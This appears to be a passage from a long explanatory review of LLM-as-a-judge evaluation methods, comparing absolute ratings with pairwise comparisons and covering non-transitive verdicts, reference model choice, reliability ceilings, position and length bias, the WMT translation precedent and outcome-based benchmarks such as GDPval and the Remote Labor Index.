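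Averaging several people's ratings can also contradict the majority's preference. If two annotators each give X a 5 and Y a 4, and a third gives X a 2 and Y a 5, most of them prefer X but Y has the higher average. The third annotator may care more about the difference, or may simply use more of the scale. Extending an earlier theorem, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that a shared scale is not enough to resolve this ambiguity. The annotators must also agree on the best and worst possible answers and give them the same numbers. Gold answers can produce this agreement in translation, but not for stories, which can be excellent in many different ways.

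The criticism also applies to comparisons. People may prefer model X's answers more than half the time and still prefer model Y overall because X sometimes fails catastrophically. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose leaving the aggregation to the annotators, who read several outputs from each model and estimate the probability that one model is better than the other.

The researchers tested this method with 90 crowd workers, who read stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat the smallest, and the human and the largest to tie. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, while average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two.

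This is weaker evidence against ratings than the count suggests. The average ratings also ranked the four models by size, although two of the three gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The paper reports that its tests had power close to 1 at the observed differences, which is hard to reconcile with those two results. The ratings failed most clearly by placing the human writer 0.39 points below the largest model instead of level with it, but the expectation of a tie comes from another study. The new method also has a drawback, since it doesn't measure how much better one model is than another.

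No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves report some contrary evidence. In 2016, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, tried ratings from 0 to 100 alongside comparisons and found that the rankings from the two methods correlated strongly. They adopted ratings the next year. Translation is a favourable case, however, because annotators can consult gold answers. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating automatic ratings, repeats the objection to averaging but suggests that both averages and separate ratings are useful in practice. That seems reasonable, since the theory shows that averages can mislead but the experience with translation suggests that they often don't.

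### Non-transitive verdicts

All of this assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Real judges can have *non-transitive* preferences. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. In a milder violation, the judge calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie, but prefers A to C.

Cycles between whole models don't require a judge with cyclic preferences. Suppose three models get these ratings:

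| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that such cycles are common when the alternatives are nearly equal. Mean ratings cannot form a cycle, and in this example they tie.

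Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the problem with 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities for the two verdicts.

GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5's preferences were non-transitive on 21–23% of prompts in both cases, and the order of the answers influenced its verdicts on more than 96% of them. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of them, so order was not the only cause.

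With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when they balanced the order of the responses. When they assigned the order at random and asked the judge only once, a few cycles appeared. The win rates were still not exactly consistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

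The researchers then used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference model, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any given pair of rankings.

Xu and colleagues attribute these shifts to the judge's non-transitive preferences. The example of X and Y suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because changing the reference model reversed their order even though the judge was perfectly consistent. Small random differences between closely matched models would also move some of them up or down a place. The shifts are good evidence that the reference model matters, but they don't show how much of the effect would disappear with a better judge.

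Newer judges seem to produce very few cycles. Brocai and Becker checked sets of three texts in their readability and essay tests, and cycles made up 0.0% of the sets for every judge. Nearly all the violations were of the milder kind, with two ties and a winner, and affected between 3.6% and 29.3% of sets. These need not be errors, because a judge may be unable to distinguish A from B or B from C and still detect the larger difference between A and C.

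Ratings can produce the same mild violation if small differences count as ties, as Wang and colleagues allow. With a tolerance of 0.4, a rating of 5.3 ties with both 5.0 and 5.6, but 5.6 beats 5.0.

### Comparing every model with every other

Instead of using a fixed reference model, the judge can compare every pair of models in a *round robin*. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and compared the ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation rose from 82.1% with AlpacaEval's single reference model to 86.3% with the round robin.

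Twenty models form 190 pairs, so these figures correspond to 17 and 13 pairs in the wrong order. Both rankings include a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. Without it, the correlation was 63.2% with the single reference model and 68.4% with the round robin, or 35 and 30 pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for length helped much more than adding opponents, though the human ranking was also adjusted for style, which favours rankings corrected for length.

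The gain from the round robin probably comes from the extra opponents, not from the Bradley-Terry fit. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, reports that average win rate against all rivals, average rank and Bradley-Terry scores put models in the same order. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models by the data dashboards they build, also found that average win rates, Bradley-Terry scores and a Bradley-Terry variant gave the same order. A fit is more useful when some pairs have met more often than others, as in Chatbot Arena, where a plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents.

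The disadvantage is that adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by choosing each opponent according to the results so far, much as a binary search narrows down a position in a sorted list. A new model then needs about five opponents, and the final ranking agrees with the human one almost as well as the ranking from a full round robin does.

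The ranking from a round robin still depends on which models take part. Suppose X and Y from the first example are compared with each other and with the two reference models. X has an average win rate of 50% and Y has 37.5%. If two more models that always score 6 are added, X falls to 30% and Y to 32.5%, so Y now ranks higher, although neither X nor Y has changed. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge this kind of effect but found that it was rarely a problem in their data.

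### Why a middling reference model works best

Many leaderboards will keep using a single reference model because it requires fewer comparisons, so it matters which one they choose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judge models compare all 231 pairs of their 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. This let them rank the models using each of the 22 as the only reference, and see how closely each ranking matched the one based on all pairs.

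The match was best for reference models near the middle of the ranking and worst for those at the top and bottom, so a plot of correlation against rank forms an inverted U. The table gives Kendall correlations for seven of the 22, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the average share of prompts on which the judge reaches different verdicts for two competing models when comparing each with the reference model.

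| Reference model | Correlation with full round robin | Correlation with human ranking | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.486 | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.879 | 0.486 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

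Using Gemma as the reference model put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, while using OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, put 21 in the wrong order. The choice of reference model also affected the ranking of 11 models on AlpacaEval, where 1 of the 55 pairs was in the wrong order with Mixtral 8x22B as the reference and 11 were with the much weaker Falcon 40B.

The agreement with people was lower and less regular. The full round robin had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and several single reference models did better, probably in part by luck. A good reference model brings the ranking closer to the one the judge would produce by comparing every pair, but it cannot correct the judge's preferences. o3 was the worst reference model by either standard. Choosing a poor reference model can lower agreement with people as much as choosing a poor judge. Across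 the five judges, the gap in this agreement between the best and worst reference models ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared every pair.

The reason is that a prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the reference response. Suppose 21 models, which form 210 pairs, are each compared with a reference model and there are no ties. If 10 models win on a prompt and 11 lose, the prompt separates 10 × 11 = 110 pairs. If only two win, it separates 2 × 19 = 38, and if none win, it separates none. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so two thirds of the comparisons don't help to rank those models by a simple count of wins. o3's figure in the table is somewhat better because the judge also distinguished clear wins from slight ones.

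Uninformative prompts also increase the number a test needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. To detect this with a probability of 80%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need 617 such prompts. The total depends on the reference model:

```
o3 Mini (61% informative):  617 / 0.61 = about 1,012 prompts
o3 (45% informative):       617 / 0.45 = about 1,372 prompts
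```

Both totals are more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard. An advantage of 60% is much easier to detect and needs 251 prompts with o3 Mini or 341 with o3. With an average reference model, a test that also uses the size of each win reduces the number of prompts needed to detect the smaller advantage from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside reference model when evaluating three models or fewer, since comparing all the pairs requires no more comparisons. If a study asks whether a new method improves on an old one, the old one is the natural reference. For a leaderboard, they recommend picking a model from the middle of a similar leaderboard and testing the choice on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative reference models.

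Which reference model counts as middling depends on the models being ranked. DaVinci-003 was a reasonable opponent for the small models of 2023, and o3 Mini, the default in one current version of Arena-Hard, was the most informative of these 22. Against a group of much stronger models, o3 Mini would lose on most prompts and become as uninformative as o3 was here. A leaderboard that replaces its reference model to avoid this has to repeat the old comparisons with the new one, because win rates against different opponents aren't comparable.

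### Ratings without a reference model

A model's mean rating doesn't depend on other models, so it stays the same when they join or leave the leaderboard. A judge can also mark two answers as equally bad by giving each a 1, whereas in a comparison it can only call them equal. But the result depends, perhaps heavily, on the steps of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues found that two of their judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected. With such judges, the ranking depends mostly on a few steps near the top.

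Statistical models can estimate the steps instead of assuming that they are equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing. It can be written as the odds of getting a rating of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

log odds = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the language model's ability, δ the prompt's difficulty, α the judge's severity and τₖ the threshold for a rating of *k*. Suppose θ − δ − α is 1. If the threshold for a 5 is 0, a rating of 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 4. If the threshold for a 7 is 3, a rating of 7 is about 0.14 times as likely as a 6. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a threshold in place of an opponent. It also separates the judge's severity from the language model's ability, so a language model doesn't rank higher merely because its judge was lenient.

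The thresholds have to be estimated for each judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that, on a five-point scale, one language model may use all five ratings and another only three. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied Rasch analysis to ratings that language models gave when asked questions about comments, such as how respectful or insulting each comment was. Some of these questions were spaced similarly on the scales derived from people and from language models, which suggests that people and language models can partly share a scale.

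A Rasch model addresses only some of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objections. Its thresholds measure how hard it is to get from one rating to the next, which may differ from how much a user values the improvement. A 7 may be rare because perfect answers are hard to write, even if most users would be just as happy with a 6.

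## Which protocol separates models more reliably

An evaluation is *reliable* if repeating it with different prompts and judges would rank the models in the same order. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. A reliable ranking can still be wrong if the judges share a bias.

### Sources of variation in a rating

Ratings vary partly because some models are better than others, some prompts are easier and some judges are stricter. Easy prompts and strict judges don't affect the ranking if every model gets the same prompts and judges, because they raise or lower all the ratings equally. *Interactions*, where a prompt or judge favours particular models, do affect it. For example, a maths prompt favours a model that is good at maths (a model-by-prompt interaction), and a judge that likes bullet points favours a model that uses them (a model-by-judge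 interaction). The remaining variation comes from combinations of all three and from random differences between repeated ratings.

Anand measures each source by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let M be the variance between models, MP the model-by-prompt variance, MJ the model-by-judge variance and R the rest. If *j* judges each rate a model's answers to *p* prompts once, then

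```
error variance = MP / p  +  MJ / j  +  R / (p × j)
reliability    = M / (M + error variance)
```

A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in the models' final scores comes from lasting differences between them. Adding prompts shrinks the first and third error terms. It leaves the second unchanged, because a judge's taste for a particular model affects that model's answers to every prompt. With one judge and an ever larger number of prompts, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

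```
ceiling = M / (M + MJ)
```

Suppose M is 4, MJ is 2, and MP and R are both 30:

```
1 judge,  30 prompts:         4 / (4 + 1    + 2   + 1)    = 0.50
1 judge,  120 prompts:        4 / (4 + 0.25 + 2   + 0.25) = 0.62
1 judge,  unlimited prompts:  4 / (4 + 2)                 = 0.67
4 judges, 30 prompts:         4 / (4 + 1    + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.70
```

Four judges with 30 prompts give each model 120 ratings, as many as one judge with 120 prompts. But the four judges' ratings are more reliable than a single judge's could be with any number of prompts.

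### Ceilings for ratings

Anand estimated these variances for 14 language models, each with three prompt configurations, which made 42 entries to rank. Nine judge models rated every answer three times from 0 to 5 with the same general rubric. The prompts were samples from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, plus a set that Anand had selected because it separated models well. (The last set used a slightly different group of entries.)

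| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine-judge estimate | Judges needed, six-judge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, the usual minimum, with 30 prompts. None of the nine-judge ceilings reaches 0.8, although Arena-Hard's is close and was estimated from only 17 prompts, so its true value could be above 0.8. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a second copy of another judge, so the six-judge results are a better guide to a current evaluation. They suggest that one good judge can be enough if the prompts separate models well.

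Ranking similar models is harder. On MT-Bench, prompt configurations accounted for more than half of the variance between entries, and when Anand ranked the models alone, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Among ten current frontier models, differences between entries explained only 2.8% of the variation in MT-Bench ratings, compared with 15.7% for Arena-Hard.

### The ceiling for comparisons

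For comparisons, Anand tested 12 models against a fixed reference model, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. Four judges compared each pair of answers twice in each order. Removing incomplete data left 11 models and 19 prompts. The variance between the models' win rates was 0.0801 and the model-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so the ceiling is 0.0801 / 0.0812, or 0.986. This fits the 2023 warning by Zheng and colleagues that ratings are likely to change more than comparisons when the judge changes.

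With so few models, the estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, so they were easy to separate. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first, with an interval reaching down to 0.824. Anand points out that even this is higher than the ceilings for ratings, which the paper gives as 0.600 to 0.798. That range leaves out the three highest ceilings for the six current judges, 0.829 to 0.929, so the advantage of comparisons over ratings from good judges could be small. Because the test used a single reference model, its ceiling doesn't reflect how much the ranking would change with a different reference model.

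Part of the advantage probably comes from differences in how judges use a rating scale. Suppose one judge gives models X and Y average ratings of 2 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 4. Both judges put Y first, but they disagree about the size of the gap, which adds to the model-by-judge variance. Win-or-loss verdicts leave out much of this disagreement. A low ceiling on the reliability of ratings therefore doesn't always mean the judges would rank the models differently.

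### Position bias in comparisons and in rubrics

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. In Anand's test, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The gain varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Position bias could therefore change the models' order against a common reference model, which it would not do if every model gained equally.

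Suppose models X and Y each win 50% of the time, averaged over both orders. X wins 2 points more often in first place than in second, and Y wins 16 points more often. An evaluator who always shows the tested model first will get 51% for X and 58% for Y, a gap of 7 points between equal models. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit of published evaluations reported controlling the order, although some of the others may have used ratings of single answers, where the problem doesn't arise.

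A different position bias can affect ratings when the judge's instructions list and describe the possible scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing from such a list is like answering a multiple-choice question. They arranged five score descriptions in ten orders so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position about 20% of the time.

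On sets of stories and news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 26–28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last 29–31% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The order of the descriptions changed which answer got the highest rating on 15% to 41% of prompts. For judges that benefited from averaging over random orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

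### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

The variances also show how far apart two models' scores must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Anand calls this the minimum detectable difference and calculates it as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For MT-Bench prompts with one judge, 30 prompts and the general rubric, the error variance is about 0.051:

```
1.96 × √(2 × 0.051) = 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale
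```

Using all 80 MT-Bench prompts lowers this only to 0.54, because the model-by-judge variance remains. Anand compared these thresholds with improvements that published papers had reported, after converting ratings to the same scale. The figures assume one judge and, for comparisons, both orders of the answers:

| Evaluation | Smallest detectable difference | Median published gain | Gains below the threshold |
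|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench ratings, 80 prompts | 0.54 points out of 5 | 0.17 | 17 of 17 |
| Comparisons, 500 prompts | 10.1 percentage points | 7.0 | 37 of 53 |
| Comparisons, 805 prompts | 9.8 percentage points | (same 53 gains) | (same 53 gains) |

A second judge lowers the threshold for comparisons to 7.1–7.5 points, which leaves 27 of the 53 gains below it.

Comparisons can have a reliability ceiling of 0.986 and still miss a gap of 7 points because the win rates in Anand's test ranged from 10% to 87%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Even with unlimited prompts, a model-by-judge variance of 0.0011 gives a threshold of 1.96 × √0.0022, or 9.2 percentage points, for distinguishing two models. Reliability describes how well an evaluation separates a particular group of models, so a high value for a varied group is weak evidence that the evaluation can separate two models with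 similar scores.

These thresholds apply to the claim that one model is better according to current judges in general. A paper that claims only that one model gets a higher score from GPT-4 as the judge doesn't need to count disagreement between judges as error. With 30 prompts, the threshold for this narrower claim is 0.34 to 0.49 points, depending on the prompt set. The median MT-Bench gain of 0.17 is still well below this range, though using all 80 prompts would lower the threshold.

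The comparison with published results is also weak because Anand estimated the variances from models of many kinds, while papers often compare two versions of one model. Such versions probably give similar answers, and judges may disagree less about them, which would make smaller differences detectable. The results are good evidence that many papers report gains without enough support, but they don't show that most of those gains are false.

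### Better instructions and gold answers for ratings

Changing the instructions can improve ratings without extra queries. MT-Bench's own judging template uses a 1–10 scale and includes gold answers written by GPT-4 for questions in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand compared it with the general 0–5 rubric using the same 38 entries, 33 prompts and eight judges.

The share of the variation due to differences between entries rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The highest reliability a single judge could reach with any number of prompts rose from 0.623 to 0.798, still just short of 0.8. With 30 prompts, a reliability of 0.8 required 3 judges instead of 18. Reaching 0.75 required 77 prompts with one judge and 30 with two.

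The template, the scale and the gold answers all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Gold answers probably contributed on questions with one correct result, because a judge can check a response against them instead of solving the problem. This helped GPT-4 in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. But an incorrect gold answer could lead every judge to reject the same correct response. The judges would then agree closely, so the mistake would not show in the reliability figure.

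### Agreement with human rankings

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of both protocols against a human ranking in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They had 12 judge models rank 18 language models and compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Kendall correlations with the human ranking for four of the judges. The ratings columns use each model's average rating, and the comparisons columns use a Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons between all pairs of models.

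| Judge | Arena-Hard prompts: ratings | Arena-Hard prompts: comparisons | AlpacaEval prompts: ratings | AlpacaEval prompts: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

For the two OpenAI judges, the better protocol depends on the prompts, and the differences are small. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o put 10 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 models in the wrong order with ratings and 15 with comparisons. For Llama, comparisons were far better. Many of the weaker judges' ratings were nearly the same, so the models' average ratings were too close to separate them. When the researchers converted Llama's ratings on the AlpacaEval prompts into wins and losses, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.73.

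Comparing every pair in both orders also took 17 times as many verdicts as rating every answer. When Gao and colleagues gave both protocols the same number of verdicts, ratings did slightly better with strong judges and comparisons did better with weaker ones. On a fixed budget, adding prompts helped more than making more comparisons on each prompt. Under both protocols, the judges agreed with people much less often when the models were similar in quality.

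Chatbot Arena's ranking comes from people comparing answers, which should favor judges that also compare. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) instead started from experts' ratings of replies to hate speech and converted them into wins and ties. They then tested 12 open models as judges, using both direct comparisons and ratings converted in the same way.

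Agreement with the experts did not differ significantly between ratings and direct comparisons, whether the two replies answered the same hateful message (*p* = 0.073) or different ones (*p* = 0.188). The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Many judges gave every reply the same rating, which produced a kappa of 0 and lowered the average for ratings. When a judge varied its ratings, they could agree with the experts more than direct comparisons did. For example, on the coherence of replies to the same message, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.35 with ratings and 0.25 with direct comparisons.

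Neither study shows that the more reliable protocol for a group of judges is also closer to human opinion. When a weak judge gives nearly constant ratings, comparisons are safer for ranking models. The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of protocol if the judge is strong.

### The precedent of machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the same choice years before language models became common judges. The annual WMT evaluation began with rating scales in 2006 and then changed to relative ranking, in which annotators put several translations of a sentence in order. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) explains that the main aim was to rank systems, so an absolute score was unnecessary. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that annotators agreed with each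 other, and with their own earlier verdicts, more often when they ranked translations than when they rated them.

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2016 trial, in which relative ranking ran alongside the 0–100 ratings, a method the organisers called *direct assessment*. For the official ranking, researchers ordered up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, which produced 569,287 pairwise comparisons. For direct assessment, crowd workers saw one translation with a human reference translation of the same sentence and used a slider to rate how well it expressed the meaning of the reference.

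One reason to show translations one at a time was that the organisers had found a bias in relative ranking. It favoured systems whose translations often appeared beside poor ones and disadvantaged systems whose translations often appeared beside good ones.

Direct assessment needed strict quality control. The organisers hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and excluded workers who did not rate the damaged copies clearly lower, which removed about half of the ratings. They then adjusted the remaining ratings for each worker's average and spread, so that strict and generous workers counted equally.

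Across seven language combinations, the correlation between the systems' scores under the two methods ranged from 0.920 to 0.997. The same system came first under both methods in five of the seven, and in the other two the official ranking treated the leaders as tied. The two methods ordered 242 of the 264 pairs of systems the same way, and the official ranking treated 15 of the other 22 pairs as tied.

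The results were this close even though individual verdicts were inconsistent. In the relative rankings, kappa averaged only 0.36 between annotators and 0.53 between annotators' verdicts and their own earlier ones. Much of this inconsistency averaged out over hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

Direct assessment also took less work. In *Direct Assessment*, a presentation at the conference, Graham (2016) estimated about 2.5 hours of work per system, compared with 8 for relative ranking. Crowd workers could do much of the direct assessment for translations into English. Relative ranking produced a slightly larger number of significant differences between systems, but Graham called the comparison unfair because one ranking of a translation could count for several systems that had produced identical text.

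Agreement between the methods did not show that the rankings were right. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared later WMT ratings with a more detailed method in which professional translators marked individual errors. The two system rankings correlated weakly for English to German and negatively for Chinese to English. When professional translators gave simple ratings, their rankings mostly matched those from the detailed method. The problem was probably who gave the ratings and under what conditions, rather than the use of ratings itself.

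### Reliable verdicts with a shared bias

Comparisons can be more reliable than ratings even when features such as an assertive tone influence them more. If every judge favors that tone, the preference adds to the variance between models, just as a real difference in quality would. A preference held by only one judge instead adds to the model-by-judge variance and lowers reliability.

Suppose the models' true quality has a variance of 4 and the model-by-judge variance is 1. Now add a preference for tone that all judges share, with a variance of 4 and no relation to quality. For one judge with unlimited prompts, the results are:

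```
Without the shared preference
  reliability:               4 / (4 + 1)             = 0.80
  correlation with quality:  √(4 / 5)                = 0.89

With the shared preference
  reliability:               (4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 1)   = 0.89
  correlation with quality:  √(4 / 9)                = 0.67
```

The bias makes the evaluation more reliable and less valid. More judges with the same preference would raise reliability further without correcting the ranking.

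The study of hate speech shows a gap of this kind. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B compared replies for coherence, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, but OLMo agreed with the experts at only 0.21. Across all settings in which the replies answered the same message, OLMo's comparisons averaged 0.39 with other judges and 0.11 with the experts. The gap was smaller for its ratings, at 0.12 with other judges and 0.06 with the experts. Some of the gap may come from the experts' labels, in which about half of the pairs were ties. If two judges pick the same winner in a tied pair, they agree with each other but not with the label.

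Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar gap in whole rankings when they tested reference models. The best reference models closely reproduced the judge's full ranking, but not the human one.

Judges can also share biases. In Anand's tests, answer length explained 13–17% of the variance between models on the public prompt sets. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but the relationship disappeared on the selected prompts, many of which set explicit limits on format or length. Evaluators can reduce this kind of bias through their choice of prompts, but adding judges may not reduce it.

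A panel of judges from one company is especially likely to be less independent than it appears. Anand found that open models from different families disagreed with each other roughly twice as much as models from the same family did, even after adjusting for how they used the scale.

Anand also tested whether a more reliable ranking is closer to expert opinion, using SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The Kendall correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving before the largest panels. The judges identified the experts' top three systems 23–32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance, and neither more judges nor more articles improved this.

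## What either protocol says about usefulness to people

Bansal and colleagues present their reversal as evidence of gaps in how researchers evaluate the "real-world utility" of language models. But their experiment collected only judges' opinions and measured no real-world outcomes. Nobody in it needed an answer or acted on one.

A response is useful if it leads to a good outcome for the person who asked. For example, an egg comes out as the cook wanted, a broken program runs, or an expert accepts a report without redoing it. Ratings and comparisons can at best predict such outcomes.

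An evaluation can also measure an outcome directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, each with help from one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and each participant spent up to a full working day on it. Ratings and comparisons are popular largely because they take much less time and effort.

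### Which protocol is closer to real use

Most people who ask a chatbot a question see only one model's answer. This favours absolute scoring, in which the judge also sees one answer. Hsee's experiments with dictionaries and CD players give this argument some support, suggesting that a difference that decides a comparison may be one that nobody would notice when using either product alone.

In absolute scoring, the judge sees a single answer, as a user normally does, but the judge doesn't act on it. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg finds out whether the advice worked, while the judge has to score it without trying it. A user can also be harmed by a fault without noticing it, such as a missing warning about a dangerous drug interaction. A judge is more likely to spot that omission when a second answer includes the warning, so a comparison can predict the outcome for users better than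 absolute scoring, even though users rarely see two answers.

Comparisons more closely resemble the situation of someone choosing between products. A buyer, however, chooses a model for many tasks and can also decide to buy neither. Suppose two firms test models X and Y, one on legal contracts and the other on meeting notes, and count how many drafts their staff could send without changes:

| | X's win rate against Y | X's drafts fit to send | Y's drafts fit to send |
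|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 70% | 5% | 4% |
| Meeting notes | 70% | 96% | 95% |

The win rate is the same in both firms. The first should probably use neither model, and the second could use either.

Ratings can show whether an answer is good enough only if the scale has a point that means "good enough". The 2023 scale had none, so its ratings don't show how many of Alpaca's responses were good enough. Even with such a point, an average can hide unacceptable answers. If 5 is the lowest acceptable rating, a model rated 7, 7, 7 and 3 averages 6 but gives one unacceptable answer, while a model rated 5 every time averages only 5 but gives none. Someone who can't check every answer might sensibly prefer the second model.

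### Using a professional's work as the standard

An evaluator can make a comparison more meaningful by choosing the reference response carefully. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) uses work by human professionals. Experts in 44 occupations contributed tasks from their jobs and their own finished work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compared that work with a model's attempt, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie.

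The notes in *Expert Parity Trajectory* give results from October 2025. The tasks took an average of seven hours, and the experts who did them had an average of 14 years of experience. The last column below applies the rule used earlier, in which a tie counts as half a win:

| Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Win or tie | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.1% | 13.5% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 41% |
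| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 10.9% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 33% |

The headline figure usually counts wins and ties together, which suits the question of how often a model at least matches an expert. But it is higher than an ordinary win rate, and a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. Models won or tied 45–56% of the time on tasks of up to two hours, and 25–37% on tasks of eight hours or more. These figures are from an early stage of the benchmark, but OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

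A client might accept a model's work even if it loses to an expert's in a comparison. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures acceptance on 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers look at the model's work next to the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's. They see a reference response, as in a comparison, but give an absolute verdict.

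新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, gives the results from July. Reviewers accepted Claude Fable 5's work on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8's on 8.3% and GPT-5.5's on 6.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still lead with 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. A ranking alone would put Fable 5 well ahead of its rivals without showing that it failed more than four projects out of five.

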